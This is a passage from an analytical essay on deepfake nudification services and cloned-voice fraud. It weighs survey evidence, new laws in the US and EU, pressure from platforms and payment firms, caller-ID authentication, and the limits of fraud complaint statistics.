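The different questions may explain part of the gap in the last column, but not why one survey found six times as many victims as the other. Steel's sample is more doubtful. Of 9,098 parents who saw the consent form, which included the survey questions, only 967 agreed to let their child take part. Of the 936 teenagers who then started, 264 gave an age outside the range, although the panel company had recruited them through their parents. It is also hard to believe that more than half of American teenagers had used such tools by January 2025 when only 31% of the teenagers in Thorn's survey had heard the term "deepfake nudes".

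Thorn's 6% is more plausible but probably too low. About a quarter of the 24 young people who admitted making an image of someone else said they had never shown it to anyone, so the person in it may not know it exists. That sample is too small to support firm percentages.

The evidence on trends is weaker still. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examined 24,105 sexual fakes from the anonymous forum 4chan and found that 55.8% of the targets were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies. The paper presents this as a shift towards people the users know. But the earlier studies covered dedicated websites and collections of AI models, where celebrities may always have been more common, so some of the difference could come from where the researchers looked.

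### What the laws require

The Take It Down Act gave American platforms a year to prepare. Since 19 May 2026, they have had to remove an intimate image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request, according to the FTC (2026), which enforces the rule.

Forty-eight hours is a long time to leave a social media post up. Most tweets get nearly all their views within two days, so a platform could obey the law and still remove an image after almost everyone had seen it. The 48 hours also start only when the victim finds the image and reports it. In Thorn's survey, 35% of victims had reported the user responsible. Late removal still matters to a student whose classmates might otherwise come across the picture next month.

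The Act covers the spread of images, not the tools that make them. In May the FTC sent warning letters to 12 nudification services, which face penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. The FTC objected that the services gave victims no way to request removal, which a service could apparently fix by adding a form.

Few American laws on intimate deepfakes address the tools that make them. Ding and colleagues read 63 such state laws and found that only five explicitly targeted technology companies. Minnesota went further in May 2026 and prohibited websites and apps from offering nudification. By July the company behind X's chatbot had sued to block the law, arguing that it violates free speech. Techdirt, which has no sympathy for the apps, considers the law far too broad and clearly unconstitutional. A legislature that acts quickly may therefore lose the time it saved when its law is challenged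 in court.

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, notes an exception for systems with adequate technical safeguards. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

Nine of the ten most visited AI nudifiers were still open to users in Germany and Italy on the first morning of the EU's ban, Mantzarlis (2026) reported in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*. The ten had drawn 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Their main safeguard seemed to be a box for users to tick saying that they had consent. The journalists tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated photo to avoid using a real person's. None rejected it because of its content, and six produced a nude for free. This doesn't prove that the sites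 would accept a photo taken without consent, so Mantzarlis calls for a legal way to test them with donated photos.

The tenth site, governed by Estonian law, appeared to have gone offline, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). Ireland's AI office, which has to oversee many of the large technology companies, was five months old. Austria had not yet named an authority to enforce the ban, according to a press release from the country's Green party, Grüne (2026), which had campaigned for it. The first-day count shows that most of the services did not expect to be punished straight away, though it can't show whether the ban will eventually work.

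### Companies that could cut the services off

Nudification services depend on ordinary businesses. Ding and colleagues cite an Indicator audit of 85 nudification sites. Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and 53 let users sign in with a Google account. Any of these companies can end a contract without waiting for legislation.

The clearest example came on 6 May 2025, when the large site that had taken in users driven off Reddit shut down permanently. It had over 650,000 users and said a "critical service provider" had withdrawn. One company's decision thus removed the site a year before the federal removal rule took effect. But the site had already operated for about seven years, and it is not publicly known which company withdrew or why. The provider may have acted because the Take It Down Act, signed later that month, was about to become law.

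In 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress a person in a photo or put them in a bikini. Users had downloaded these apps 705 million times, and the apps had earned $117 million, part of which goes to the stores. Apple and Google removed dozens of them, but only after press coverage. A few months earlier, the Dutch organisation Offlimits (2025) had found no dedicated nudification apps in either store and concluded that the stores had successfully banned them. Both findings can be right, because the Tech Transparency Project also counted apps that could make such images but weren't dedicated to it. Many of the 705 million downloads were probably of general photo editors, so the total is a poor measure of how many people made nudes.

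Events moved faster at X, where a partial block failed. From late December 2025, users asked X's chatbot to undress people in photos, and it posted the results in public replies. On 9 January X limited the feature to paying subscribers, but journalists found that non-subscribers could still use the same model through its website and app. In April NBC News reported that Apple had threatened to remove the chatbot from its store.

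The companies did less elsewhere. In 2025, 47 state attorneys general asked payment firms, including Visa, Mastercard and PayPal, to cut off sellers of these tools, and asked search engines to stop directing people to them. Meta blocks searches for terms such as "nudify" and sued one provider, but AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X* cites research showing that the problem persisted. In December 2026, Indicator's journalists found that Meta was still carrying advertisements for the platform behind one of the ten services.

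A company can therefore act much faster than a law once it decides to, but most of these decisions followed bad publicity or official pressure. This fits Anderson's rule, since the host or card network can prevent some of the harm and suffers almost none of it. Customers also move to other services. After a site for sharing AI models banned those depicting real people, users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them elsewhere. Two of the services Mantzarlis examined appeared to run on an open-weight model, which no supplier can withdraw.

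Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (*Targeted and Ignored*, 2026) propose combining the two routes, with a legal duty on app stores, payment firms, hosts and domain registrars to check whom they serve. Their search for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament shows why one intervention is rarely enough. For 26 members, search engines still listed pages from sites that were already offline, for instance because the authorities had seized them. They conclude that deepfake pornography affects one in six women members, a figure that includes women named on pages that merely link to the tools. They found live fake images of eight members, all women.

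### Cloned voices

By early 2023 a public website could clone a voice from about a minute of audio. People misused it within days, and the company responded by limiting the feature to paying customers, who were easier to trace. The first response lag was very short, but other companies soon offered similar services. In 2025 Consumer Reports tested six and found that four had no technical check that the speaker had agreed. Users only had to confirm that they had the right to clone the voice, much as nudification sites ask users to tick a box. A stronger check makes the speaker read a randomly chosen sentence aloud, so an old recording won't pass.

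One defence against fraudulent calls, a system for authenticating caller ID called STIR/SHAKEN, is older than the tool. Since 30 June 2021 the United States has required large phone companies to use it on the internet-based parts of their networks. The company where a call starts adds a digital signature with one of three grades. An A means that the company knows the customer and that the customer may use the number shown, a B means that it knows the customer but not whether they may use the number, and a C means that it only passed the call on from elsewhere. The company that delivers the call checks the signature.

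Older telephone equipment can't carry the signature, so a call that passes through it arrives unsigned, much as a photo loses its Content Credentials when it is uploaded. In 2024 fewer than half of calls still had a signature when they arrived. This resembles the two-sided problem in the theory of standards, because a phone company that signs every call gains little if the next network discards the signature.

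Even a correct signature covers only the number, not the voice. In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's primary election, thousands of voters got calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote. The phone company that put the calls on the network had given them an A, although the number shown belonged to someone who had nothing to do with them. The company later agreed to pay $1 million. A criminal can also rent a real number and get a legitimate A, just as an email forger can register a domain and publish a correct DMARC policy.

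Some banks made themselves vulnerable to voice cloning by letting customers identify themselves by voice. In February 2023 a journalist used a cloned voice to get into his own British bank account. A bank can fix this alone by asking for something besides the voice, and it has a reason to, because it may have to repay a customer whose account a thief empties. Theory therefore predicts a short lag between the threat and the defense.

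### What complaints can prove

A documented case proves that something is possible and shows when it first happened. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call with faked colleagues. Such frauds are no longer only theoretical, but the case doesn't show how many others there were that year.

Totals of reported losses to impostors have the opposite weakness, because they include all kinds of impostors, even those who sent a text message pretending to be a bank. Americans told the FTC they had lost about $2.6 billion to impostors in 2022, $2.7 billion in 2023 and $2.95 billion in 2024. Reported losses did not explode in the two years after voice cloning became easy, rising by about 13%, but a large rise in cloned-voice fraud could be hidden in a total this big.

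Counting only the complaints that mention AI doesn't solve the problem, because victims have to guess whether AI was used. A frightened parent on a bad phone line can't tell a cloned voice from an actor's. In the invented example below, the amount of fraud stays the same while news reports make victims more likely to complain and to suspect AI.

| | Before the news reports | After |
|---|---|---|
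| Successful impostor calls | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Calls that used a cloned voice | 200 | 200 |
| Victims who complain | 5% | 10% |
| Clone victims who suspect AI | 50% | 80% |
| Other victims who suspect AI | 1% | 5% |
| Complaints that mention AI | about 10 | 65 |
| Share of those that are right | 51% | 25% |

Complaints that mention AI rise more than sixfold, although criminals have not changed their methods, and three quarters of the later complaints are mistaken. A better estimate would need recordings of a random sample of fraudulent calls, which phone companies and banks rarely have.

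### Older frauds and older defences

Many fraud researchers think most fraud still works without AI. Criminals phoned grandparents, pretending to be a grandchild in jail, long before anyone could clone a voice. The caller's crying disguises the voice, and a second criminal who plays the lawyer soon takes over the call. If a bad imitation already fools enough people, voice cloning improves a part of the fraud that wasn't holding criminals back.

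The argument is weaker for frauds that depend on a voice the victim knows well, such as a manager's, and it doesn't apply to nudification, where AI removed the need for the skill that had kept most people from making such images. For phone fraud, though, it means that defences against the rest of the scheme remain useful. Hanging up and calling the person back on a known number works equally well against a clone and an actor, and a family can adopt the habit without anyone else's help.

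Banks can also act when a customer sends money. Since October 2024 British payment firms have had to reimburse most customers whom criminals trick into sending a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000. The sender's and the recipient's firms split the cost, so both have a reason to question a suspicious transfer, whatever the customer heard on the phone.
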